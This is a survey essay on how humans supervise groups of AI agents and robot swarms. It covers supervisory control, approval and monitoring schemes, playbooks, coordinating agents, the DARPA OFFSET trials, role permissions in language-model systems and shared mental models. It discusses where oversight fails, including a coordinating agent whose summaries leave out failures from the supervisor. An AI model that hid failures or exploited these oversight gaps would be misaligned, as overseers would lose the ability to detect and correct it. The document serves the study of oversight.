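# Human oversight of groups of AI agents through roles, shared mental models and explained plans

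## What it means to supervise many AI agents

Human oversight of AI agents means directing software or robots that choose their own steps to complete a task, noticing when they go wrong, and correcting them. Engineers have studied versions of this work since the 1960s, in spacecraft, aircraft and power stations. The supervisor, the person who does this work, used to oversee machines that were each built for one job. Now one person can start dozens of agents built on language models in an afternoon, and these agents divide tasks, exchange messages and act faster than anyone can read.

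A developer might have three coding agents open in three terminal windows, with one building a web page, one repairing a fault in the server code, and one writing tests. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same set-up as its example of ordinary work with such tools. Suppose the agent repairing the server code stops to ask whether it should skip a bad record or abandon the whole import. The developer is reading the new page and misses the question, so the agent sits idle for twenty minutes. Meanwhile, the third agent has misread the specification and is writing tests that treat the fault as correct behaviour. Its window looks normal because text scrolls past just as it does when the work goes well. This mistake will probably waste more time than the missed question, because later work will rely on the tests.

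The 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed said that errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, yet these were the signals they missed most consistently. Some could tell that an agent had stopped only by watching for an animated icon to stop moving. The developers lost track even though they were experienced users, but their habits may not be typical because all 14 worked in one research organisation and half were doctoral interns.

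### Separate tasks, hierarchies and peers

The developer's three agents are parallel agents, which run side by side on separate tasks. The interviewees most commonly ran three at once, though one had spread small, isolated jobs across 20 cloud sessions. Their supervisor has to see whether each agent is working, finished, stuck or waiting for an answer, and be able to answer, redirect or stop any one of them without disturbing the others.

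But keeping the tasks separate takes effort. In another of Long and colleagues' examples, one task corrects how a list of support tickets splits into pages, and another lets users export the list. Both turn out to change the same file. The agents then form a collective, a group whose actions affect one another, and the supervisor needs to see the dependency between their tasks as well as the agents. One interviewee found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

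In a hierarchy, a coordinating agent assigns work to the other agents and reports on it, so the supervisor deals with one agent instead of twenty. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, described a person working through one computer that serves many lower-level controllers, with further levels beneath if the job demands them. It also noted that activity at one level of a hierarchy tends to be hidden from the others, which is efficient in normal operation but makes it very hard to work out the system's state when something abnormal happens.

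The supervisor of a hierarchy therefore needs to see which agent has received which assignment and what evidence supports the coordinating agent's reports. The supervisor also needs to be able to bypass the coordinating agent, open a lower agent's work and stop it directly. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted some displays to give direct access to the details and others to work through what they called "an honest and trustworthy broker". Honesty is difficult to ensure, because a supervisor who reads only summaries can't detect a failure that the coordinating agent leaves out.

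Agents can also divide the work among themselves, through messages or a common task list, with no agent in charge. The supervisor then learns rather little by watching them one by one, because the work depends on agreements between them about which agent has taken on what, which agents are waiting for its result, and what happens if it drops out. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that connecting agents does not settle these matters. There is also no obvious agent to instruct, and correcting one may achieve little if the others keep sending it work under the old plan. The supervisor therefore needs controls that act on the whole group: rules about which agent may take which task, control over access to tools and shared files, limits on messages between agents, and a stop command that reaches all of them. The National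 Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) listed the management of several interdependent AI systems, and the behaviour that emerges from them, among the problems that still needed research.

### The supervisor's work

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. The supervisor sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and intervenes when necessary, but doesn't steer each action. The engineer Thomas Sheridan wrote the standard description of it. The name comes from an analogy with managing people, where staff turn general directives into detailed actions and summarize detailed results for their boss. In the strict sense of the term, the computer closes the control loop itself by acting, sensing the result and adjusting, while the person sets the starting conditions and occasionally intervenes. A coding agent that edits a program, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again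 fits this strict sense quite well.

Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps. Planning is deciding what to hand over, with what subgoals, and when to shut the automation down. For the developer, this includes deciding which tasks can run together and what will count as finished. Instructing is entering the plan into the computer. Sheridan later called this step teaching, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) equates it with configuring and prompting AI agents. Monitoring is watching normal operation and making small adjustments. Intervening is interrupting the automation to stop a task, start a different one or deal with an emergency by hand. Learning is using the experience to improve the next plan.

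In *Automation*, a short later statement, Sheridan adds diagnosis as a separate step between monitoring and intervening. This seems right for software, because when a test fails, the cause may lie in the program, the specification or the test, and finding out which can take longer than the repair.

The steps of supervision repeat at different speeds. A supervisor makes small adjustments from moment to moment while monitoring, takes longer to go from intervening to giving new instructions, and applies lessons to planning only after a long delay. Someone supervising one agent can work through these loops in order, but with several agents the loops overlap, and the same person may be planning for one agent while monitoring a second and diagnosing what a third has done.

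Sheridan's five stages date from the age of autopilots and industrial robots, whereas AI agents choose their own methods. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own projects and had them draw diagrams of what they did. The researchers revised Sheridan's stages into seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix, and update assets. Waiting is now a separate stage. Teaching now comes after review, which suggests that developers give much of their instruction after seeing what the agent made of the first request. Updating assets means turning guidance that the developer keeps repeating into something reusable, such as a standing instruction file.

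*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* raises a deeper difficulty, which is that Sheridan's framework was developed for physical systems with a clear ground truth. A pilot can check whether an aircraft is at the set altitude, but two competent developers can disagree about whether an agent has improved a program. Sheridan and Hennessy partly allowed for this, writing that nobody ever fully understands the real process under control and that there are usually as many definitions of good performance as there are people.

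### Approving, watching and reviewing

A supervisor can deal with an agent's action before, during or after it. Sheridan and William Verplank marked these points on a ten-level scale of automation, which is reproduced in *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024). At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person about the action in plenty of time to stop it. At level 7 it does the whole job and reports afterwards. More recent writers speak of a human in the loop, on the loop and after the loop.

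An air traffic controller who accepts or rejects the software's proposal for keeping two aircraft apart is in the loop. This may be the safest of these positions for a single grave decision, but with many agents it becomes a stream of approval requests, and Mirsky and colleagues note that repeated requests burden the user. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) describes how approval can also lend a process only the appearance of human judgment, when a person's job is to approve a decision that the computer has in effect already made.

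A supervisor who watches agents and can stop them does not have to handle their requests, but must notice a problem, understand it, and act before the harm is done. Some processes are too fast for that, such as fuel injection in a car engine. Manheim and Homewood also doubt that watching in real time as an agent changes a complex program means much, because even its developers often do not understand what a change will affect. They prefer to check such changes with tests and formal guarantees.

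Reviewing agents' actions after they happen does not interrupt anyone. This suits actions that people can undo without too much effort or loss, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, but it offers little protection if an agent deletes a database that has no backup.

In practice, a supervisor will treat different actions by the same agent differently. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) says that a live check requires a limit on the agent's authority, a checkpoint placed according to risk, an independent basis for the person's judgment, and a decision that actually stops the action. A step that only reads a file may need no interruption. An escalation policy separates the two kinds of action by specifying when an agent should pause and refer a decision upward. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats escalation as central because one person cannot review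 every decision of a fleet and has to ration attention. But Mirsky and colleagues observe that escalation does not help when it reaches someone without the context, time or expertise to decide.

A good part of supervising agents happens before they start a task. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and identified two forms of oversight that start this early: configuring the agent and planning the task with it. They also identified real-time monitoring and review afterwards.

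### Oversight and control

Recent papers that try to separate "oversight" from "control" disagree on how to distinguish them. Manheim and Homewood borrow from the literature on company boards, where control is the capacity to start, limit or end an action and oversight is watching what others do without doing it oneself. Applied to AI, control takes place before or during operation, at the level of the task, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place at the level of policy and governance or after the event, and often serves to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid future ones. By these definitions, a company would control a purchasing agent by building in a spending limit and oversee it by auditing its purchases each month.

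The distinction between control and oversight depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, as Manheim and Homewood admit. When a human inspector checks the output of an automated production line, the inspection is a control if managers count the inspector as part of the production system, but oversight if they draw the boundary just before the inspector. Manheim and Homewood also recognise "active" oversight, in which someone monitors a running system and triggers a control when something goes wrong.

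Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use "oversight" more broadly in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework from a multidisciplinary seminar. They define it as a deliberate human activity that consists of both monitoring and intervening, and the person doing it must be able to recognise when to act and have the power to do so. *When Agents Act Unwatched* also includes the ability to stop an action in oversight, and uses "governance" for whatever makes an organisation answerable for that action. So when the developer halts the agent that is writing bad tests, Manheim and Homewood would call the halt control, while the other two papers would count it as part of oversight.

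The choice of word matters little, because the two camps agree on the substance. Manheim and Homewood argue that any oversight meant to prevent harm must end in some form of control, and Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A developer who receives perfect logs every evening may learn a lot from them, but the logs arrive too late to prevent anything that happened that day.

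### What the supervisor knows, notices and can bear

A mental model is a person's representation of how something behaves, used to explain and predict that behavior. Operators need one because, as Sheridan and Hennessy put it, no training covers the right action for every circumstance, so people reason from what they believe about the system. Those beliefs can be wrong, and so can the designer's. One way to check operators' beliefs is to ask them how likely the system is to respond in each possible way to a given action, then compare their answers with what happens. An operator who makes many confident but wrong predictions is overconfident and needs better training or information. For a group of agents, the model has to cover both what each agent can do and how the agents affect one another. Psychologists say a team has a shared mental model when its members hold compatible models of the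 task and of each other.

Situation awareness concerns the present moment and has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The developer perceives that an agent has stopped, understands that it is waiting for a decision about bad records, and anticipates that the tests for that part of the program will have to wait too. A scrolling log helps with the first level at best. A good mental model helps with the other two, but someone who understands an agent thoroughly may still not know what it has done in the last ten minutes. Tsamados and colleagues describe the result as the out-of-the-loop problem, in which an operator with little awareness is slow to spot a fault or unable to respond to it properly.

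Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's limited mental and physical capacity. The simplest way to measure it is with a questionnaire. In the best-known one, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It is direct and easy to use, but people usually fill it in after the task, so a mild overall score can hide five very bad minutes. Physiological sensors can track heart rate and its variability, pupil size, eye movements or the electrical activity of the brain continuously, without interrupting the person. Their readings are harder to interpret, since pupils also respond to light and the heart to exertion or alarm. The timing of demand also matters. Sheridan lists erratic workload among the ways in which automation alienates people from their work, and a supervisor of many agents may have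 nothing to do for a quarter of an hour and then face three questions at once. A supervisor with little to do may also have lost track of the agents, so a low workload score does not show that supervision is going well.

### Where the proposals part

Advocates of roles and chains of command think a supervisor can manage a group of agents once each agent has named duties, permissions and a reporting line, because the supervisor then knows which agent to ask and which to stop. Others, drawing on team psychology, prefer to work on shared mental models, because they attribute failures to people and agents having incompatible understandings of the task and of one another's abilities. A related proposal is for the agents to explain their joint plans, so that the supervisor can judge a plan directly instead of inferring it from scattered actions.

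All of these views face the objection that human attention limits oversight. Reports and explanations take time to read, and people are prone to automation bias, accepting a system's output without checking it adequately. Others conclude that organisations should handle oversight through teams, procedures and outside checks, rather than leaving it to a lone supervisor.

These positions differ on three questions. The first is how many agents one person can supervise before their performance suffers, which researchers call fan-out. The second is whether better information helps supervisors intervene better or only makes them feel better informed. The third is whether the roles people assign to agents still apply once the agents begin to organise themselves.

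## The case for roles and chains of command

A supervisor with twenty agents can instruct each one in turn, or can state a goal for the group and let software decide which agent does what. Advocates of roles and chains of command favor the second approach. Their strongest argument is that some kinds of command take more effort from the supervisor with every added agent, while others take about the same effort for five agents as for a hundred.

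### How effort grows with the number of agents

Michael Lewis and his colleagues call this growth command complexity. The idea comes from computer science, where programmers judge an algorithm by how much longer it takes as its input gets larger. Sycara and Lewis distinguish three cases in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*. An operator who draws a region on a map and orders a search does the same work whether five aircraft carry it out or fifty, so the effort is constant, or O(1). If the operator sets a separate route for each aircraft, the effort is proportional to the number of aircraft, n, or O(n). If the aircraft must all attack at the same moment, the operator has to fit each route to the others, and the effort grows faster than n, which Sycara and Lewis write as O(>n).

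Their example of the last case is two robots pushing a box, one at each corner. When the operator moves the first robot, the box turns, so the operator moves the second to straighten it and then has to return to the first. Neither robot is hard to drive, and the extra work comes entirely from the dependency between them. Dependencies can multiply quickly, since 4 agents form 6 pairs and 20 form 190. Few tasks link every pair, but a supervisor who coordinates the agents by hand has to find out which pairs matter. A developer has much the same problem when two coding agents change the same file.

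Sycara and Lewis thought that O(>n) control would be extremely difficult even with few robots. Operators also reach their limits fairly soon when robots work independently. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) reports that people who set waypoints for robots in a search-and-rescue task were at or over their limits with 12. With independent robots, an organisation can at least add operators. Lee and colleagues gave 24 robots to teams of two, and pairs who took 12 robots each searched somewhat larger areas than pairs who shared all 24, though they found no more victims. On those figures, an organisation needs another operator for every dozen robots, whereas it can command more robots to search a region without adding anyone.

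With O(1) commands, the robots and their software still have to handle the coordination. Sycara and Lewis acknowledge that designers fix much of a swarm's behaviour in advance, which makes it hard for people to redirect. In their experiment, however, 32 participants helped a simulated swarm collect information that appeared at random places. Some selected groups of robots and switched them between general-purpose behaviours, while others placed beacons that influenced any robot nearby. A program written for the task did better than the participants in open spaces, but those who selected groups overtook it as obstacles and walls made the environments more complex. This suggests that a supervisor can add something useful without steering individual robots, at least where the program's designer has not foreseen the conditions.

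### Calling a play

Group commands are only useful if they can express more than "search there". *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) models such commands on the plays used in team sports. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know what to do and how much they may decide for themselves. In the software version, the supervisor and the agents share a model of the task as a tree, with the goal at the top, subtasks below it and individual actions at the bottom.

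Suppose a supervisor with six drones wants pictures of a warehouse after a fire. The supervisor calls a play named "survey building" and points to the warehouse. The play already contains the subtasks of flying there, photographing the walls, photographing the roof and coming back. The supervisor adjusts the play for that day, perhaps by telling the drones to stay upwind of the smoke, and leaves the software to work out which drone photographs which wall and from what height. If the roof pictures are blurred, the supervisor can go one level down the tree and repeat only that branch.

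With a playbook, the supervisor can decide each time how much to delegate. A hurried supervisor can call a play and accept its defaults, while one with a particular worry can specify a single branch in detail. Miller and Parasuraman therefore redefine the "level of automation" as a pattern of roles and authorizations attached to tasks. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, a system has one level at a time, whereas in a playbook the drones might choose their own routes while the supervisor keeps the right to approve any flight close to a neighbouring house.

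The main test used RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) ran three experiments in which people supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opposing robots. The participants used plays, manually set waypoints, or both. Flexible delegation improved performance, but eight robots is fewer than the dozen at which Lee and colleagues' operators reached their limits. The two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the result is better evidence that plays help people command a small team well than that plays let them command a much larger one.

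Plays are also written for particular situations. A supervisor who has called a play successfully thirty times may call it again when it only roughly fits, and its name on the menu doesn't show the mismatch. Adjustable details help if the supervisor notices which one is wrong.

### Matching agents to roles

A play specifies jobs but not which agent does each one. Automatic role assignment makes that choice, starting from a list of the roles and what each requires, such as a downward-facing camera. The software rules out agents that lack the requirement and gives every remaining pairing of agent and role a score. The score might combine distance, battery charge and the value of whatever the agent is already doing. The software then looks for the combination of pairings with the lowest total score, and repeats the calculation when an agent fails or a new role appears.

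The lowest total cost is often not what one gets by giving each agent its favourite role. Take three agents and three roles, with these costs:

| Agent | Role 1 | Role 2 | Role 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 3 |

The lowest total cost is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, with agent A in role 2, B in role 1 and C in role 3. A's own cost is lowest in role 1, but putting A there leaves B with a cost of 9 in either remaining role. The best total is then 1 + 9 + 3 = 13, with B in role 2 and C in role 3. The other four assignments have total costs between 19 and 27.

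A person can check six assignments by hand, but ten agents can fill ten roles in 3,628,800 ways. Standard algorithms find the best assignment without trying them all, whereas a person choosing agents one at a time during a mission will probably miss it.

Some systems have the agents help assign tasks. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) describes the contract net, a scheme from 1980 in which a manager agent announces a task, the other agents bid for it, and the manager gives it to the best bidder. The manager does not need to know every agent's circumstances, but the order in which it announces tasks can change the total. If the manager in the example announces role 1 first, A's bid of 1 beats B's bid of 2, and the total can't fall below 13. If it announces role 2 first, A wins that role with a bid of 2, B and C win the roles that suit them, and the total is 7.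 A supervisor who sees only the winning bids would not notice a problem in either case.

Roles are useful for oversight mainly because a role can outlast the agent that fills it. If B breaks down, another agent can take over role 1 and the supervisor's command still applies. This works only if the software can reassign roles. Moore warns that systems that tie each role permanently to one agent are simpler to design but adapt poorly when that agent fails.

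The costs have to include everything that matters, because the software can't account for anything left out. Role assignment also needs communication, which Sycara and Lewis say slows role-based systems prohibitively as the number of robots gets large. They say that subteams can form and coordinate well within a very large population, but the whole population can't coordinate in the same way. This is a practical reason to group agents into teams and put something in charge of each team.

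### A coordinating agent between supervisor and team

Jessie Chen, Michael Barnes and colleagues developed RoboLeader for the US Army Research Laboratory. It is a software agent that manages a team of robots on a person's behalf. In the simulation Chen, Barnes and Kenny used in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, the operator was responsible for four ground robots. When something changed during the mission, RoboLeader could revise the robots' plans. The operator could then work with one revised plan for the team, instead of having to notice the change, work out which robots it affected and reroute each of them.

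A later version of RoboLeader coordinated aerial and ground robots that were trying to surround moving targets. *Effectiveness Of Roboleader For Dynamic Re-Tasking In An Urban Environment* varied how much of this work the agent did and whether participants had a display of how well they were trapping the targets. With full automation, RoboLeader surrounded the targets more effectively than the human operators did. Surrounding a moving target is an O(>n) task for a person, since each robot's best position depends on all the others, so one would expect a coordinating agent to do it well.

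But a supervisor needs to do more than hand over the coordination. *Human-Agent Teaming For Robot Management In Multitasking Environments* comes closer to testing the benefit to the person. Participants managed the routes of their own manned ground vehicle, an aerial robot and a ground robot while watching their surroundings for threats. They detected more threats when RoboLeader, the coordinating agent, handled the routes semi-automatically or fully automatically, apparently because they had more attention to spare. However, someone who is better at spotting threats outside the vehicle will not necessarily be better at spotting a bad route from RoboLeader.

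Even with a coordinating agent, the supervisor's effort may vary. In the first experiments, reported in *Roboleader*, Chen, Barnes and Qu (2010) found that people's ratings of their own workload depended on how many robots they had, their gender and their ability to control their attention. People with better spatial ability found more targets. A chain of command that suits one supervisor may therefore be too much for another with the same robots and software.

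Larger forces need more than one level of command. *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management* (Voshell, Tittle and Roth, 2016) describes a chain of command for air combat. Battle managers direct several teams, pilots lead teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and a pilot may form smaller teams of uncrewed vehicles. A leader can delegate only in line with the commander's intent and within the authority the leader has received. Battle managers make broad decisions over longer periods, and pilots make narrower ones quickly. If the enemy shoots down a team's leader or jams its communications, another member can take over.

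Voshell and colleagues offer this as a concept and report no experiment. Like Gaube and colleagues, they warn against holding a person responsible for failures while the automation has the authority to act. To avoid this, they want people to be able to see what the automation is doing and about to do, and to redirect it. Both become harder with each extra level in the chain of command, since reports can lose information on the way up.

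### One commander and a hundred robots

The largest trial of these ideas with physical robots took place in OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Two teams built complete systems for sending swarms of small drones and ground vehicles through mock towns at army training sites. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the people who commanded one team's swarm, and they answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

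The system combined plays, role assignment and a program between the commander and the robots. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan and tried it in simulation. A plan was a tree of tactics, another name for plays, such as surveilling a building, cordoning off an area or exploring an interior. Some tactics began immediately, others when an earlier tactic finished, and others only when the commander gave a signal. A typical plan had one phase for gathering information, a second for finding an important target and a third for securing it. The commander decided when each phase began.

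The plan called for roles and groups of vehicles. After the crew put the vehicles in the launch area and switched them on, the software assigned those roles to whichever vehicles were on the network, so the plan could still work if a drone failed to start.

During the mission, the commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a model of the town. The commander triggered the plan's signals and called extra tactics when something unexpected happened. For each tactic, the commander could pick individual vehicles, name a labelled group, or leave the choice to a central program called the dispatcher. The dispatcher chose suitable vehicles near the target and turned the tactic into instructions for them. To surveil the outside of a building, for example, it needed drones of any make with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Vehicles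 planned their own routes. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so the software could swap in a fresh drone during a tactic when another ran low.

The final exercise ran from 3 to 19 November 2021 at Fort Campbell. Two commanders took turns, and Adams and colleagues collected data in 12 of the team's 20 shifts. Because of rain, four of those 12 used only simulated vehicles and took place in a hotel conference room. On the main days the swarm had 81 to 93 physical vehicles, usually with some simulated ones.

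On 16 November, with senior visitors watching, the team wanted to launch every vehicle it had. The commander loaded the plan at ten o'clock and started eight tactics within seconds, and 74 physical vehicles took part over the next 35 minutes. Nobody could have entered a separate route for each vehicle in that time.

#### How often the commanders were overloaded

To estimate workload, Adams and colleagues had the commander wear a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and they added a microphone and a noise meter. Every five seconds, an algorithm turned these signals into an overall workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range. The paper reports 3.2%, apparently from dividing 377 by the 11,804 estimates in the normal range instead of by the total.

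The abstract nevertheless says that the commanders crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both statements are true because the crossings were numerous but mostly short. They occurred in 8 of the 12 shifts, but at five seconds each they add up to only about 31 minutes in nearly 17 hours. They also came in clusters. During the 35-minute visit on 16 November, 16.2% of the estimates showed overload. The longest unbroken spell, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came the next day while the commander was trying to issue tactics through a failing communications network. The 3% average is not very reassuring if overload occurs when the robots most need help.

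The shift with the highest share of overload, 9.5%, was a simulated one with a swarm of only 26 vehicles, so the number of vehicles was evidently not the main source of strain. The commanders said much of it came from having to choose vehicles one at a time. One commander felt "red lined" in an early shift that mixed real and simulated vehicles, because the dispatcher assigned both kinds without distinction. The commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew. One of the commanders said that when they could not rely on automatic assignment, they "could not split attention to focus on any higher level tasks".

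This is probably the best evidence in the study for commanding by role. The same people, using the same interface, found the work manageable when they could issue group commands and struggled when they had to go back to controlling vehicles individually (O(n) control). It also shows how the method can fail, because the dispatcher matched vehicles to tactics by equipment and distance and at first did not distinguish simulated drones from real ones.

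The commander also depended on the link to the vehicles. On 17 November, some older drones began to fall out of the sky in strong wind just after launch. The commander's display was not receiving the vehicles' positions, and the commander could not start ordering those drones home until the connection returned several minutes after launch. In another shift, the positions arrived at least half a minute late, and one commander called this "flying blind".

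#### What the exercise leaves open

The workload figures are less exact than they look. The headset had no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used an average visual workload from a model of a different task, although they expected vision to be one of the main demands on the commander. The figures would therefore miss a moment of purely visual overload. Stress also raised the commanders' heart rates, which probably inflated the estimates of physical effort.

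Both commanders had been with the project since October 2017, had helped to develop the system, and spent several hours a week using the interface. The study does not show how an ordinary soldier or firefighter would manage after a week's training. Recognition was also easy for the robots, because DARPA had marked buildings, hazards and targets with printed tags that a simple camera could read. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the commander's workload might increase if the system sometimes misidentified real objects.

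Only one person commanded the swarm, but other people changed the batteries, watched for safety and ran the dispatcher. Another team member often told the commander which plans and tactics to issue.

The study's most important limit is how it measured success. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but on the visitors' day the mission was largely to keep as many vehicles as possible active. They did not compare this way of commanding the swarm with another, or measure how many of the robots' mistakes the commander noticed and how quickly. The study provides strong evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred robots, but much less evidence about whether that person can oversee them, if oversight includes catching errors.

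The programme's other team reached a similar result with its own software. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* that in the same month one user controlled 174 physical vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. They also drew on playbooks, breaking missions into tactics and then into simpler robot behaviours. Their vehicles could message one another directly, while those in Adams and colleagues' system relied on a central base station. Because two separate teams reached these numbers, the first result is less likely to have come from one clever interface. Neither number is a fan-out in the strict sense, because neither team showed that every vehicle stayed above a set level of performance.

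### Roles as permissions in language-model systems

Systems of agents built on language models use much the same structure. Moore calls a coordinating agent with workers below it the manager–worker pattern and notes that its roles are usually fixed. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the pattern to drug discovery, where an agent may have to search the literature, pick a protein to target and run resource-intensive simulations of how molecules bind to it. Some earlier systems in the field imitated a whole pharmaceutical company, with an agent for each position.

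Mozi has a coordinating agent, which Cao and colleagues call a supervisor, above a research worker and a computation worker. When a scientist makes a complex request, the supervisor writes a plan with as few steps as possible, up to a fixed limit. It gives the first step to a suitable worker and checks the result. It then continues, changes the plan, or stops because it has enough information. At the end, it combines the results into a report. Each worker has its own instructions and sees only its own part of the conversation.

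For long jobs, Mozi follows workflows that people laid out beforehand, which serve the same purpose as OFFSET's mission plans. For example, a workflow can require the system to prepare a protein's structure properly before simulating how molecules bind to it. The workflow pauses for a scientist at points of high uncertainty, much as OFFSET's plans waited for the commander's signal.

Mozi's roles also come with permissions. Many systems assign a role by telling a language model that it is, say, a literature researcher, but the model may not stay within that description. In Mozi's strict mode, the program removes every tool that the role does not need. The research worker can look things up but can't start a compute-intensive simulation, because it lacks the command to start one. Mozi also has a permissive mode for debugging, in which every worker gets every tool, so the roles limit very little.

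Permissions of this kind have O(1) command complexity, because a supervisor can write one list of tools for literature researchers and it will limit every such agent, whether there is one or fifty. The supervisor does not need to read the agents' messages to know that none of them can overwrite the experimental data, and the limits still apply when the supervisor is away. A coding team could do the same by letting test-writing agents read the whole program but change only the test files.

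But permissions restrict the kinds of action an agent can take, and a permitted action can still be a mistake. In an example from Cao and colleagues, an agent picks a form of a protein that has nothing to do with the disease, which makes all the later computation scientifically worthless even if every step runs correctly. The research worker could make that mistake using only the tools its role allows. They claim in their abstract that Mozi can "completely mitigate error accumulation", but permissions and a fixed order of steps can't guarantee that. Someone still has to recognise at a checkpoint that the protein is the wrong one. The benchmark results in the abstract measure how accurately the system orchestrates its work, so they do not show how often a scientist would catch the mistake.

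## The case for shared mental models

A scientist at one of Mozi's checkpoints can reject the wrong protein only if they know roughly how the research worker picks proteins and where it tends to go wrong. A list of permissions doesn't include this knowledge. Psychologists who study teams would call it part of the scientist's mental model, and they have long argued that people work better together when their mental models are compatible. People who apply this argument to agents hope that supervisors and agents will need fewer messages and corrections if the supervisor can predict what the agents will do and the agents can predict what the supervisor wants.

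### Coordinating without talking

The idea of shared mental models began as a way to explain why expert crews often coordinate smoothly while saying very little. In *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993) set out the standard explanation that each member has a working picture of the job and of the other members, and that these pictures lead them to expect the same things.

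In a two-person drone crew, one person flies and the other works the camera. The camera operator knows that wind drains the battery and that this pilot always turns back early rather than land on a low charge. When the wind picks up, the operator photographs the damaged wall before the others, without either of them speaking. Without that knowledge, the pilot would have had to explain the change of plan while fighting the wind, or the crew would have come home without the most important picture.

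The camera operator may know that wind drains batteries, which is knowledge of the task, and that the pilot turns back early, which is knowledge of the team. Cannon-Bowers and colleagues originally listed four kinds of model, covering the equipment, the task, the way the team interacts and the individual teammates. Narayanan and Feigh, in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, follow later researchers in reducing these to a task model and a team model. They add that team models are less stable, because they depend on who is in the team as well as on the situation. When a new pilot takes over, the camera operator needs a new team model but can keep the same task model.

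### Agreeing and being right

Two people can hold the same model and both be wrong. To show how, it helps to know how researchers measure these models. A common method is to give each person a grid of concepts and ask how closely each pair is related. Suppose the drone crew learned their work on an old version of the software, in which a drone that lost its radio signal flew home. In the current version it stays where it is. Here are their ratings from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related), next to the ratings that would describe the current software:

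| Pair of concepts | Pilot | Camera operator | Current software |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low battery, fly home | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Low battery, hold position | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Lost signal, fly home | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Lost signal, hold position | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Low battery, lost signal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fly home, hold position | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two crew members' ratings correlate almost perfectly with each other, at 0.98, but only weakly with the drone's real behaviour, at 0.20 for the pilot and 0.22 for the camera operator. If the two had disagreed, one of them might have asked a question. Instead, when the signal drops, both will walk to the launch pad to meet the drone, which will be hovering behind the warehouse.

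Real studies use more concepts and often rely on a program called Pathfinder, which turns each person's ratings into a network and measures how much the networks overlap. In another method, people arrange the steps of the job into a concept map, which shows the order in which they expect things to happen. Some researchers ask people how far they agree with statements about the task, which records what they believe but not how the beliefs connect. A prediction test, like the one Sheridan and Hennessy proposed for finding overconfident operators, checks people's answers against the system itself.

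The methods don't necessarily measure the same thing. The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) points out that each method rests on its own assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes results hard to compare. It also gives the example of a developer who mistakenly believes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, a file that tells a version-control program which files to ignore. That developer may end up sending confidential data to an outside company. A whole team could share this belief and still score very well on similarity.

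### Evidence from human teams

*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), by John Mathieu and his colleagues, reports one of the best-known experiments. Fifty-six pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a combat simulation on a personal computer. Each student filled in the grids alone, one for the task and one for the team, and a network program compared the partners' answers. Pairs whose models were more alike, on either grid, went on to work together better and perform better.

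Mathieu and colleagues also found that teamwork fully explained the link between shared models and performance. Once they accounted for how well a pair worked together, the similarity of the pair's models did not help predict the result. So a shared model helps only if it changes what people do. A supervisor who understands the agents perfectly but has no time to redirect them would gain little from that understanding.

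The most useful source for effect sizes is *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010), a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 1,511 teams. Seventeen of the studies related shared models to team process (behaviour such as planning, coordinating and backing up a teammate). The average correlation was 0.22 after adjusting for imprecise measurement. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so differences in how closely teammates' models matched were associated with roughly 5% of the differences in how well teams worked together. The strength of the link varied a lot, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus estimate that 80% of the true correlations lie between −0.06 and 0.50.

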